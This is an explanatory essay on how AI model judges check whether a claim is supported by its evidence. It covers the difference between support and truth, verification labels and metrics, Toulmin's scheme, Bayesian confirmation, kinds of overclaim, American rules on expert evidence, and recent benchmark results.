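# Whether an AI model can judge if a claim exceeds its evidence

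## The difference between a supported claim and a true one

Claim verification means deciding what the evidence establishes about a claim. Peer reviewers, editors and fact-checkers do it by reading, and software now does it too. For example, a chatbot that answers from a company's documents may send each sentence of its answer, with its source document, to a large language model that checks whether the document supports the sentence. The same method can test whether the summary of a clinical trial goes further than the trial's results. An overclaim is a claim that is stronger than its evidence justifies, for instance in causation, scope, size or certainty.

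Someone checking a claim can ask whether the evidence is enough to support it or whether the claim is true, and these questions can have different answers.

### One study, four cases

Suppose a clinic recruits 200 adults with headaches and randomly gives half of them a tablet and half a dummy tablet. Two hours later, 60 of the 100 people who took the tablet have no pain, compared with 42 of the 100 who took the dummy. The clinic concludes that the tablet relieves headaches in adults. A useless tablet would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in only about one in a hundred such trials, so the trial supports the conclusion by the usual standards of medical research.

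Suppose the clinic runs the study without a comparison. It gives the tablet to 20 adults, 12 of them have no pain two hours later, and it draws the same conclusion. The recovery rate is again 60%, but the study does not support the conclusion, because many headaches pass within two hours anyway and nothing in the study shows how many of these would have passed without the tablet.

Whether the conclusion is true depends on what the tablet contains. If it contains ibuprofen, the conclusion is true whichever study the clinic ran. If it contains only chalk, the conclusion is false, and the larger trial was the one in a hundred that misleads by chance.

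| | The tablet works | The tablet does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 adults, with a comparison group | Supported and true | Supported but false |
| 20 adults, no comparison group | Unsupported but true | Unsupported and false |

A checker who confuses support with truth still gets two of the four cases right, the top left and bottom right, because support and truth agree there. In the other two, someone who knows that the tablet is ibuprofen will be tempted to pass the study of 20 people because its conclusion is right, and someone who knows that it is chalk will be tempted to find fault with a sound trial. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

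A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a tablet should use everything she knows, including what she knew before she read the paper, because she is asking about the tablet rather than the study. But readers learn little about the study from a verdict that draws on outside knowledge of the tablet. Such a verdict is least useful for new research, where nobody yet knows the answer and readers can judge only the quality of the evidence.

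### Supported, refuted, not enough information

Many verification systems return labels that come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 short claims. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered many of them, for example by negating a claim, swapping one name for another or making the wording more specific. In a separate step, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from searched Wikipedia and labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For "supported" and "refuted", they also had to record the sentences that justified the label.

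Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. They instructed annotators to judge whether the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, without using their own knowledge of the world. FEVER therefore tests whether evidence supports a claim, although people often describe such datasets as tests of truth.

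The guidelines also had to separate missing evidence from contrary evidence. One claim in the project was "Shakira is Canadian", and Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues advised "not enough information" because a person can hold both citizenships, although most readers would call the claim refuted. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have refuted it. In the headache example, the study of 20 people leaves the conclusion undecided, but a trial of several thousand people in which the tablet did no better than the dummy would count against it.

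*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from what it had learned in training, and used a second model, GPT-4.1-nano, to check the articles' claims. Where Wikipedia covered the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 30.5%. A scheme with only two labels would mark nearly a third of the claims "unsupported" and hide how rare contradiction was. Some benchmarks use such a scheme. *TRUE* (2022), for example, reuses FEVER but counts every claim outside the "supported" class as inconsistent with its source. Other benchmarks add a fourth label, "conflicting", for evidence that points in both directions.

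The meaning of "not enough information" also depends on how much evidence was available. In FEVER, it means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim. When a judge sees only a few retrieved passages, it may mean only that the search missed the right one.

FEVER's first results also showed that a system can reach the right label without the right evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built gave the annotators' label for 50.9% of test claims, but the figure fell to 31.9% when a "supported" or "refuted" label had to come with the annotators' evidence. Part of that gap exists because the annotators had not found every relevant sentence. In about a fifth of the errors that the team examined by hand, the system had retrieved valid evidence missing from the reference set. The rest of the gap is a real problem. As Dey and Collomosse (2026) write in *The Warrant Gap*, "a correct verdict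 is not always a licensed one". They use "warrant" for the quoted passage meant to license the claim. Under their formal definition, a "supported" verdict is admissible if that passage entails the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

A claim is correct if it is true, but a verdict is correct if it matches the reference label, which a human annotator supplied and may have got wrong.

### Attribution to identified sources

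*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to machine-written text, proposing a standard called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets the standard if a typical reader would affirm it with "According to this source" placed in front. Raters first decide whether they can understand the sentence without seeing the source. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the sentence. The instructions tell them to ignore whether the source is accurate or trustworthy, which is left to a separate check.

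One of the training examples contains a claim that is unsupported but true. The source gives 1904 as the year the New York subway opened, and the machine's answer is "late 1904". Raters must mark the answer as not fully attributable, because the source does not specify the part of the year. The subway in fact opened on 27 October 1904.

Raters cannot ignore everything they know, however. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence that says the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Such knowledge helps a reader interpret the evidence. It becomes a problem when it replaces missing evidence, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about when that happens.

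### What a model judge receives and returns

A model judge is a language model that assesses a text, usually a claim with some evidence, and returns a verdict. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a claim, a document and a short prompt with instructions to judge only from the evidence and to mark the claim unsupported if any important part of it was missing, contradicted or too broad. The model returned one label and no explanation. Under the scoring rule, a claim that is true but does not follow from the document counts as unsupported.

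Other judges return much more. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter open-weights model received the claim and up to eight passages. It returned a verdict, a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it cited, the share of the claim that the evidence covered, and a written justification. An ordinary program then checked the reply for consistency and could overrule the verdict.

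A model's written reasoning, its verdict and the final label do not always agree. In one FEVER example, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and the search had found the sentence that contradicts it. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. The checking program found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. A study that records only the final label cannot show where such an error arose.

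Developers train entailment classifiers for the narrower task of sorting pairs of texts by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. General-purpose language models bring far more stored knowledge to the task, and telling them to ignore it does not always work. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had models grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The models were supposed to follow the reference even when it was wrong. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Across the judges, accuracy dropped most where an answer matched the false reference and should have been marked correct, a case that resembles the "supported but false" cell of the headache table. Grading an answer against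 a reference is simpler than weighing a study, though, so the result may not carry over.

### The basic measures

Suppose human annotators have labelled 100 claims, 80 as supported and 20 as unsupported. A model judge passes 76 of the supported claims and 9 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 85.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many of the 100 verdicts match the human label? | 87 of 100 (87%) |
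| Precision on "supported" | Of the claims the judge passed, how many did the annotators pass? | 76 of 85 (89%) |
| Recall on "supported" | Of the claims the annotators passed, how many did the judge pass? | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Recall on "unsupported" | Of the claims the annotators rejected, how many did the judge reject? | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of the two recalls? | 75% |

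A judge that passed every claim would score 80%, so an accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected agreement, usually measured by some form of the statistic kappa, accounts for this. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two raters who passed 80% and 85% of claims at random would agree on 71 claims in 100. The judge and the annotators agreed on 87, which is 16 of the 29 points available above chance, so kappa is 0.55. People do not agree perfectly either, and five annotators who labelled the same FEVER claims had a kappa of 0.68.

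AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to judges that return a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported claim scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC can't be computed for the many judges that return only a label. GPT-6 Astra's provider, for example, does not release the token probabilities that could serve as a score.

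No single figure is enough to judge a model. Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with jev-1.13.0, a far cheaper commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text. Their balanced accuracies were almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.3%. But of the 198 claims that annotators had marked unsupported, GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 as supported and jev-1.13.0 accepted 46. This second comparison is the relevant one for catching overclaims.

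Definitions also vary between papers. Saeed and Razniewski leave undecided claims out of "precision". Their Wikipedia figures work out to a precision of about 98%, even though nearly a third of the claims had no support.

### Stability, responsiveness and calibration

Repeat stability is how often a judge returns the same verdict on an identical input. Verdicts can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to hardware arithmetic, sampling software and the batching of requests. Pavlíček and colleagues also saw identical requests receive different verdicts.

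Rewording stability is how often the verdict stays the same when the wording or order changes but the meaning and evidence do not. Measuring it takes little effort because researchers don't need to know the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot show that the verdict is right.

Responsiveness is whether the verdict changes when the relevant evidence changes. A judge that answered "supported" to everything would be perfectly stable when questions were repeated or reworded, but it would have no responsiveness.

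Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the verdicts to which a judge attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct.

Authors use the word "calibrated" loosely. Some call a judge calibrated when its errors fall evenly across the labels, and others call a claim calibrated when its wording is as cautious as its evidence requires. Dey and Collomosse write that their automatic score "calibrates" against human evidence, meaning that the two agree. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier as well-calibrated because it passed all 42 of its test cases. None of these uses involves comparing stated confidence with how often the verdicts are correct.

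## What it takes for evidence to license a claim

### Toulmin's scheme

Evidence licenses a claim when it entitles someone to assert the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of such an entitlement in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains them using Toulmin's example of whether a man called Harry is a British subject.

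Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject. If asked for evidence, she offers a datum, that Harry was born in Bermuda. If asked why that supports the claim, she needs a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from datum to claim. Here the warrant is that a person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". The exceptions are the rebuttal, for example that Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has become an American. The warrant's backing is the reason to trust it, in this case the nationality laws of the time.

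The larger headache trial has the same parts. The datum is the 18-point gap in recovery rates between the tablet and the dummy. The warrant is that when patients are assigned to treatments at random, a gap this wide between the groups usually comes from the treatment. The backing is probability theory, the qualifier is "probably", and one rebuttal would be that the patients had found out which tablet they were taking. The study of 20 people also has a datum, but no sound warrant connects it to the conclusion.

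Dey and Collomosse use "warrant" for the quoted passage, which Toulmin would have called the datum. A checker can find the right passage and still have no reason to accept the step from it to the claim. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in the introduction to a collection on Toulmin's scheme, describe unstated assumptions as licences to infer rather than missing premises. A licence covers every argument of the same kind, and anyone can ask what backs it.

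### Entailment and inductive support

A valid deductive argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a good inductive argument gives its conclusion only some degree of support, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. In Toulmin's example of a deductive argument, Anne is one of Jack's sisters, and all of Jack's sisters have red hair, so Anne has red hair. As long as the premises are true, no further fact can change the conclusion. But Verheij reports that Toulmin thought such arguments were rare in practice. Someone who looked at the sisters' hair last year knows only that it was red then, and Anne may have dyed it since.

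Even the larger headache trial would fail Dey and Collomosse's entailment test if the test were applied strictly, because a result in 200 people guarantees nothing about other adults. In practice, developers usually train entailment classifiers on people's judgements of what a reader would infer, a looser standard whose looseness depends on the annotators.

Inductive support can mean that the evidence makes a claim probable or only that it raises the claim's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a test for a rare disease. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and that the test detects 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 without it. A positive result therefore raises the probability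 that someone has the disease from 0.1% to 99 in 5,094, or about 1.9%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that separates the evidence from prior belief:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a positive result occurs in ill people than in healthy ones, here 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test, 1 to 999, by this ratio gives odds of about 1 to 50 after it. The positive result makes the disease about 19 times more probable, but the person is still 98% likely to be healthy.

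Now suppose a patient has symptoms that already make the disease 30% likely. The same positive result raises that probability to 89%. The test's likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but a doctor could tell only the second patient that she probably has the disease.

A usable standard for a checker requires evidence that raises a claim's probability and raises it far enough. If a claim only had to be probable given the evidence, a checker would have to pass any claim that was already probable, even when the evidence was irrelevant, and belief bias would return. If the evidence only had to raise the probability, a checker would have to pass "this person has the disease" at 1.9%. Probability theory does not determine how far is enough.

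*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) used the Bayesian definitions to test GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged, but pairing science questions with passages that belonged to other questions lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 92.5% to 86.1% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 85.1% to 71.4%. Explanations that reached the right answer through guesswork or vague memory raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88% but hardly changed its confidence. The averages cover whatever answer the model gave each time, so they do not strictly track belief in one fixed claim.

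### The kinds of overclaim

Suppose researchers follow 4,000 male civil servants aged 50 to 65 for five years. High blood pressure develops in 160 (8%) of the 2,000 who drink coffee every day and in 200 (10%) of the 2,000 who do not. Allowing for chance, the true gap probably lies between 0.2 and 3.8 percentage points. The researchers can fairly say that, among men like these, daily coffee drinkers seem to develop high blood pressure slightly less often. Each claim below goes further in one respect.

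| Kind of overclaim | Claim | Why the study does not license it |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Coffee protects men like these from high blood pressure. | Men whose doctors had warned them about their blood pressure may have given up coffee. |
| Scope | Adults who drink coffee develop high blood pressure less often. | The study included no women and nobody under 50. |
| Size | Coffee drinkers in this group had half the risk. | Their risk was four-fifths of the other men's, and chance does not plausibly explain so large a difference from half. |
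| Certainty | The study proves that coffee drinkers in this group have a lower risk. | The gap could be close to zero, and nobody has repeated the study. |
| Outcome | Coffee drinkers in this group have fewer heart attacks. | The researchers measured blood pressure and did not count heart attacks. |

Real overclaims often combine several of these faults. The headline "Coffee prevents heart attacks" turns an association into a cause, drops the limits on age and sex, removes all doubt and changes the outcome. "Coffee may prevent heart attacks" fixes only the missing doubt. A checker that only looks for cautious words would miss the other three faults.

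Some overclaims depend on what readers take a sentence to mean. Suppose 10% of people who don't drink coffee get a disease, compared with 8% of those who do. "Coffee drinkers had a 20% lower risk" is then accurate, but a reader who takes it to mean 20 percentage points will imagine an effect ten times too large, since the actual difference is 2 points.

### A licensing relation

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a formal way to keep claims within their evidence. "Calibration" here has the looser sense of fitting a claim's strength to its evidence. Li describes a claim by its hypothesis, its strength, the conditions under which it should hold, and its status, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Every claim has a requirement, the evidence that a field demands before anyone may assert it. Every body of evidence gives the claim some support, which depends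 partly on who or what evaluated the evidence. Within a field, then:

evidence *E* licenses claim *C* if and only if the support that *E* gives *C* covers the requirement of *C*

Li separates this relation from truth, and a claim can lose its licence when better evidence arrives.

An operator then corrects overclaims. It takes the original claim and every weaker version of it, and returns the strongest one that the evidence licenses. If the evidence licenses no scientific assertion, it returns a minimal statement that the idea is only a proposal. The operator cannot strengthen a claim, so making a stronger one requires new evidence.

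One of Li's examples concerns Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose and criticise hypotheses. Saying that it discovered new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia would overstate the evidence. In Li's corrected version, the system proposed candidate drugs, and selected candidates acted against certain leukaemia cell lines in the laboratory, under expert guidance.

Each field has to supply most of the formula's content. Li lists aspects of support, including directness, reproducibility and causal identification, but gives no general rule for combining them. In the coffee example, the formula does not determine whether one study of 4,000 men is enough to say that coffee and blood pressure "are associated", so two checkers could both accept the formula and reach opposite verdicts.

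Li also offers a seven-level ladder of claims as a template, with independent replication on the fourth level and causal mechanism on the fifth. A single ladder has to rank replication and causation, although they are separate questions. The headache trial does not fit the ladder well because random assignment gives good evidence that the tablet caused the extra recoveries, even though no other clinic has repeated the trial.

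"Weaker" also needs a definition. "Coffee drinking goes with less high blood pressure among male civil servants of this age" covers fewer people than "Coffee drinking may go with less high blood pressure among adults", but it is firmer because it omits "may", so neither is simply the weaker claim. If the evidence licenses both, the operator returns both, and Li leaves the choice between them to the field's conventions, the audience and the purpose of the text.

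Li also assumes that evidence for a claim supports every weaker version at least as well. That holds if support means high probability, but it can fail if support means raised probability. Suppose someone draws a card and reports only that it is black. The report raises the probability that the card is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the probability of the weaker claim that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13. Li allows a field to adopt the assumption as a rule, but a field that does so has to say which kind of support it means.

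Because the operator can't strengthen claims, it also can't correct understatement. If a manufacturer describes a well-established side effect as "possible", the operator returns the claim unchanged, even though the evidence supports a stronger one. Li illustrates the framework with a simulation built on invented parameters and says it is not empirical evidence, so nobody yet knows whether the operator would improve real papers.

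### Expert evidence in American courts

American courts have had to decide how much evidence an expert's conclusion needs. Many once asked only whether specialists generally accepted the expert's method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to examine the reasoning themselves. Judges may consider whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method errs, what standards control its use and whether specialists accept it. The Court told judges to focus on principles and methods rather than conclusions, so a judge could assess the expert's reasoning without deciding whether Bendectin causes birth defects.

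*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) showed that judges cannot always separate an expert's method from the conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, had worked with fluids containing industrial chemicals called PCBs, and his experts concluded that PCBs had contributed to his cancer. They relied on experiments in which infant mice were injected with massive doses. They also cited a study of Italian factory workers that did not attribute lung cancer deaths to PCBs, and a study of Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil, which did not mention PCBs. The Supreme Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Several of the gaps in this case are kinds of overclaim, such as applying a result to a different population or asserting a cause that the data had not established.

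Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, objected to judging the studies one at a time, because scientists can reasonably reach a conclusion by weighing a whole body of imperfect evidence. The same objection applies to an AI model that judges a claim by checking each source separately.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs this decision. Since the rule was amended in December 2023, the party offering an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's conditions, including sufficient facts or data, reliable methods, and an opinion that "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case. The drafting committee explained that an opinion must stay within what the expert's basis and methods allow, and it advised forensic experts to avoid claiming complete certainty when their methods are subjective. This limit on opinions is close to Li's rule, although the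 court applies it to an opinion that a lawyer wants a jury to hear.

When the Bendectin case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges asked whether the evidence showed that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects, because the families had to prove that it had more likely than not caused their children's injuries. If exposed people face *R* times the ordinary risk, the exposure explains roughly (*R* − 1) / *R* of their cases, which exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. A drug that raised the risk by 50% would explain about a third of the cases among people who took it. Good evidence of such an increase could therefore license "this drug causes birth defects" without licensing "this drug caused this child's birth defect". Epidemiologists have criticised the step from a group's risk to one person's case, but the example shows how the purpose of a claim can determine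 what evidence it needs.

Model judges differ from courts in other ways. A jury can still reject an expert opinion that the judge has admitted, whereas a model's "supported" label is often the final verdict. Opposing lawyers can question the expert and produce the studies that she left out, while a model judge may receive only what someone chose to send it. *Joiner* requires appeals courts to defer to the trial judge, so two judges can reach opposite decisions about the same evidence and both decisions can stand. Researchers would call a model judge unstable if it reached opposite decisions about the same evidence.

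### Background assumptions and missing facts

Judging the small headache study depended on knowing how headaches behave without treatment. The same design can be enough when the background facts are different. In 1922, doctors in Toronto treated a handful of severely diabetic patients with insulin. They could see that it worked without a comparison group, because until then the disease had killed most children who had it within a few years. A checker who knows nothing about headaches or diabetes can't tell from the number of patients which study is convincing.

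In the formal definitions that Kim and colleagues use, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability given some background information. Whether evidence supports a claim therefore depends partly on that background, and if a prompt supplies only the evidence and the claim, the judge has to fill in the background itself.

A fact missing from the report can also defeat an inference that looks sound. Suppose the headache clinic had tested 20 useless tablets in 20 trials and published only the one that went well. A useless tablet beats the dummy by 18 points or more in about one trial in 200, so the chance of at least one such result in 20 trials is about one in ten. The published report would be word for word the same, but its result would be much weaker evidence that the tablet works. Dey and Collomosse use the label "undercutter" for a passage that supports a claim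 until a reader learns the context, and they say their method does not solve the problem.

The principle of total evidence, which many philosophers accept, requires a reasoner to use everything she knows. This seems fatal to the idea of judging support from the stated evidence alone, because a checker who sets aside some of her knowledge appears to break the principle.

The best reply is that a checker can include her assumptions in the verdict. She might write "supported, provided that the clinic ran no similar trials". Other people can then check that condition. Public registries, where researchers record trials before they begin, exist partly for this purpose. If two readers disagree about a study, they can also find out which assumption causes the disagreement.

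Probability theory rules out some assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence of a father's guilt, but would have treated a denial the same way, on the theory that violence had frightened the child. A report and a denial cannot both raise the probability of guilt. The probability before the child answers is a weighted average of the probabilities after each answer, so if one answer raises it, the other must lower it.

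No checker can list every assumption, and someone who has never heard of selective publication will not think to ask about it. Each assumption also needs its own backing. Toulmin left the standards for backing to each field, and critics replied that this would put specialists beyond outside criticism. Hitchcock and Verheij describe several answers, including a proposal by the philosopher James Freeman to sort warrants by how people establish their reliability, such as by observation or from the rules of an institution. That would let outsiders test some warrants whatever the specialists believe. Forensic dentists, for example, had long accepted that bite marks could identify a person, but in 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president found that the method fell far short of scientific standards.

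### Whether support is easier to check than truth

It is easier to check whether evidence supports a claim when the checker has everything she needs. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A computer program can verify each step of a proof without information about whether the theorem is true, even if mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the question. Medical research can't be checked as exactly, but some of its flaws are visible in the report. A missing comparison group, for example, weakens studies of tablets, diets and teaching methods in much the same way, so a checker who learns to look for one can apply that skill in many fields.

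A checker can also correct an overclaim without finding out whether the claim is true. Researchers might have to follow thousands of people for many years to learn whether coffee prevents heart attacks, but an editor can see in a minute that the study of civil servants did not measure heart attacks.

For settled facts, judging whether a claim is true is usually easier than judging whether a text supports it. Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, but deciding whether a paragraph establishes that it is Canberra takes careful reading. Judging support may also require much of the knowledge needed to judge truth. To see why the coffee study does not show causation, it helps to know that doctors sometimes tell patients with high blood pressure to cut down on coffee. A checker told to ignore what she knows about coffee may ignore this fact too.

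Judgements about whether a claim is true are also easier to check than judgements about whether the evidence justifies it. Events show whether a forecast was right, and a larger trial can show that an earlier conclusion was wrong, but neither proves that the earlier evidence was too weak to justify the claim at the time. Researchers can build test cases with known answers, for instance by deleting the comparison group from a sound report. For ordinary claims, they mostly have to compare a model's verdicts with human readers' judgements.

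## Tests against human labels of support

Matching human labels shows that a model can assess support, but only if the labels are sound and the model could not have matched them in an easier way, such as by already knowing that a claim is false.

### Recent models on tables and figures

SciClaimEval, a 2026 competition, takes claims from papers in machine learning, language processing and biomedicine. It uses most of them twice, once with a table or figure that supports the claim and once with an altered copy that should refute it. An alteration might change a number in a cell or swap two names in a chart's legend. Knowing that the claim is true does not help a judge much, because the right verdict changes with the evidence.

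In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 352 of these pairs to several recent models. In one task, a model saw one version of the evidence at a time and labelled the claim "supported" or "refuted". A pair counted as correct only if both labels were right. In the other task, the model saw both versions and chose the one that supports the claim.

| Model | Both verdicts right, one version at a time | Right choice between the two versions |
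|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.6% | 92.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the first task and 50% on the second, so the columns are not directly comparable. Even so, the best models nearly always picked the version that fitted the claim better, but misjudged one or both versions in at least a quarter of the pairs when shown each one separately.

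A combination of three models gave both versions the same label in 27% of the pairs. It labelled both "supported" in 65 pairs and both "refuted" in 31, so it leaned towards accepting claims. Changing the score required for a "supported" label improved the result by half a point at most. The models therefore seem to have required different amounts of evidence for different claims, rather than simply too little.

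Bao and colleagues reached about 98% in the official competition by finding the two appearances of each claim and marking the version with the higher score "supported" and the other "refuted". Editors and fact-checkers normally have only one version of the evidence, so the lower figures are closer to what they could expect.

Some of the labels were wrong. In one pair, the alteration made a result more statistically significant, so the claim still held. The organisers confirmed three such cases. Bao and colleagues blame most of the remaining errors on swapped legends and categories, which they consider impossible to detect from the image. But a judge of support only has to compare the claim with the chart it is given, not detect tampering. If the altered chart still fits the claim, "refuted" is the wrong label. The models could also read most of these charts. Their combined scores ranked the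 original above the altered version in 89% of the 63 pairs with swapped legends, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Accepting too much or too little

Other tests have found judges that reject too many sound claims. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 624 claims, each citing a web page. The claims came from a long report on topics from calculus to penguins. The researchers had planted errors in many of them, including wrong dates, exaggerated numbers, overgeneralisations and reversed causes. Six language models labelled the claims, and a human reviewer checked every label and settled the models' disagreements. In the final labels, the cited page supported only 115 of the 624 claims.

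The judges' agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. The six labelling models agreed with one another about as well, with an average kappa of 0.67. When the six disagreed, each matched the human reviewer's decision on support only 43% to 67% of the time. There was only one reviewer, so the study could not measure how often human reviewers would agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini were both labellers and judges, which may have raised their scores.

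Leung and colleagues summarise each judge with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65. The number of errors of each kind can be worked out from these scores and the published error rates:

| Judge | Supported claims wrongly rejected (of 115) | Unsupported claims wrongly accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|
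| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | about 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | about 12 |

Someone who wants to catch overclaims would prefer GPT-OSS-120B, although it rejects nearly half of the sound claims. Leung and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to models being too strict. That explanation fits GPT-OSS-120B but not GPT-5.4-mini, which made more than three times as many errors by being too lenient as by being too strict.

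The judges rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest planted errors, such as understated numbers and half-truths, and nearly all of those that stated the opposite of the truth. These rates may overstate how well the judges check claims against evidence. For example, one claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, but the cited textbook says the sum is infinite. A model that learned calculus in training could reject this claim without reading the textbook.

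The balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the model. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 565 claims based on sentences that cite scientific papers. For each claim, the models read the cited paper's abstract and chose "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information".

- GPT-4, the oldest of the four, had the most even results. It recovered 81% of the supported claims, 86% of the contradicted ones and 74% of the undecided ones.
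- Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 81% of the supported claims and 90% of the contradicted ones, but only 56% of the undecided ones. It called 34% of the undecided claims "supported".
- GPT-5.4 recovered 81% of the undecided claims but only 62% of the supported ones. It called 33% of the supported claims undecided.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 83% of the contradicted claims and 61% of the undecided ones, and called 29% of the supported claims undecided.

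Claude Sonnet 4.6's 34% is the most worrying of these figures for overclaims, because a claim that goes further than its source usually counts as undecided. The figures for contradicted claims are less informative, because GPT-3.5 wrote those claims by negating real citation sentences. They oppose the source outright, whereas an overclaim often partly agrees with its source. On a separate set of test claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 when it only had to tell support from contradiction, but 81.1 when "not enough information" was also a possible answer.

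Sadeghi and colleagues put GPT-5.4's caution to use in a two-stage system. GPT-5.4 first reads the abstract, and its verdict stands if it finds enough evidence for or against the claim. If it answers "not enough information", the system looks for the full paper, selects up to two passages that resemble the claim, and has GPT-4 decide. GPT-5.4 settled 67% of the claims from the abstract, and the other 33% went to the second stage. An overcautious verdict therefore leads only to extra reading, but the system does not recheck a hasty "supported" from the first stage.

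The system scored 86.7 on the test set, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4 reading abstracts alone. With only 91 test claims, the gap is about four claims. The labels also describe what the abstracts show, so a system that reads the full paper and correctly answers "supported" is marked wrong if the abstract leaves the claim open.

### When the labels are uncertain

SciHal 2025, a competition to detect unsupported statements by AI research assistants, shows how much a score can depend on the choice of test cases. The organisers took 500 questions that users had asked a real assistant. A system answered each question from scientific abstracts, and the organisers extracted claims and their references from the answers. They used a language model to plant errors in 75% of the claims. Competitors labelled each claim as entailed by its reference, contradicted by it or unverifiable.

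*Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that beat eight other teams at this task. The entry combined the votes of three small entailment classifiers, which the team had trained further on the competition's examples, and had an F1 score of 0.60. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model given only written instructions, scored 0.49. GPT-4o scored 0.43, even though the team took the majority of ten answers to each question. Newer models have since replaced both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

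All of these scores are low partly because the organisers included only claims that an expert in the subject and an automatic detector based on a language model had labelled differently. A second expert relabelled those claims, and a third settled any remaining disputes. The test therefore leaves out every claim that the first expert and the detector both found easy, so its scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary claims.

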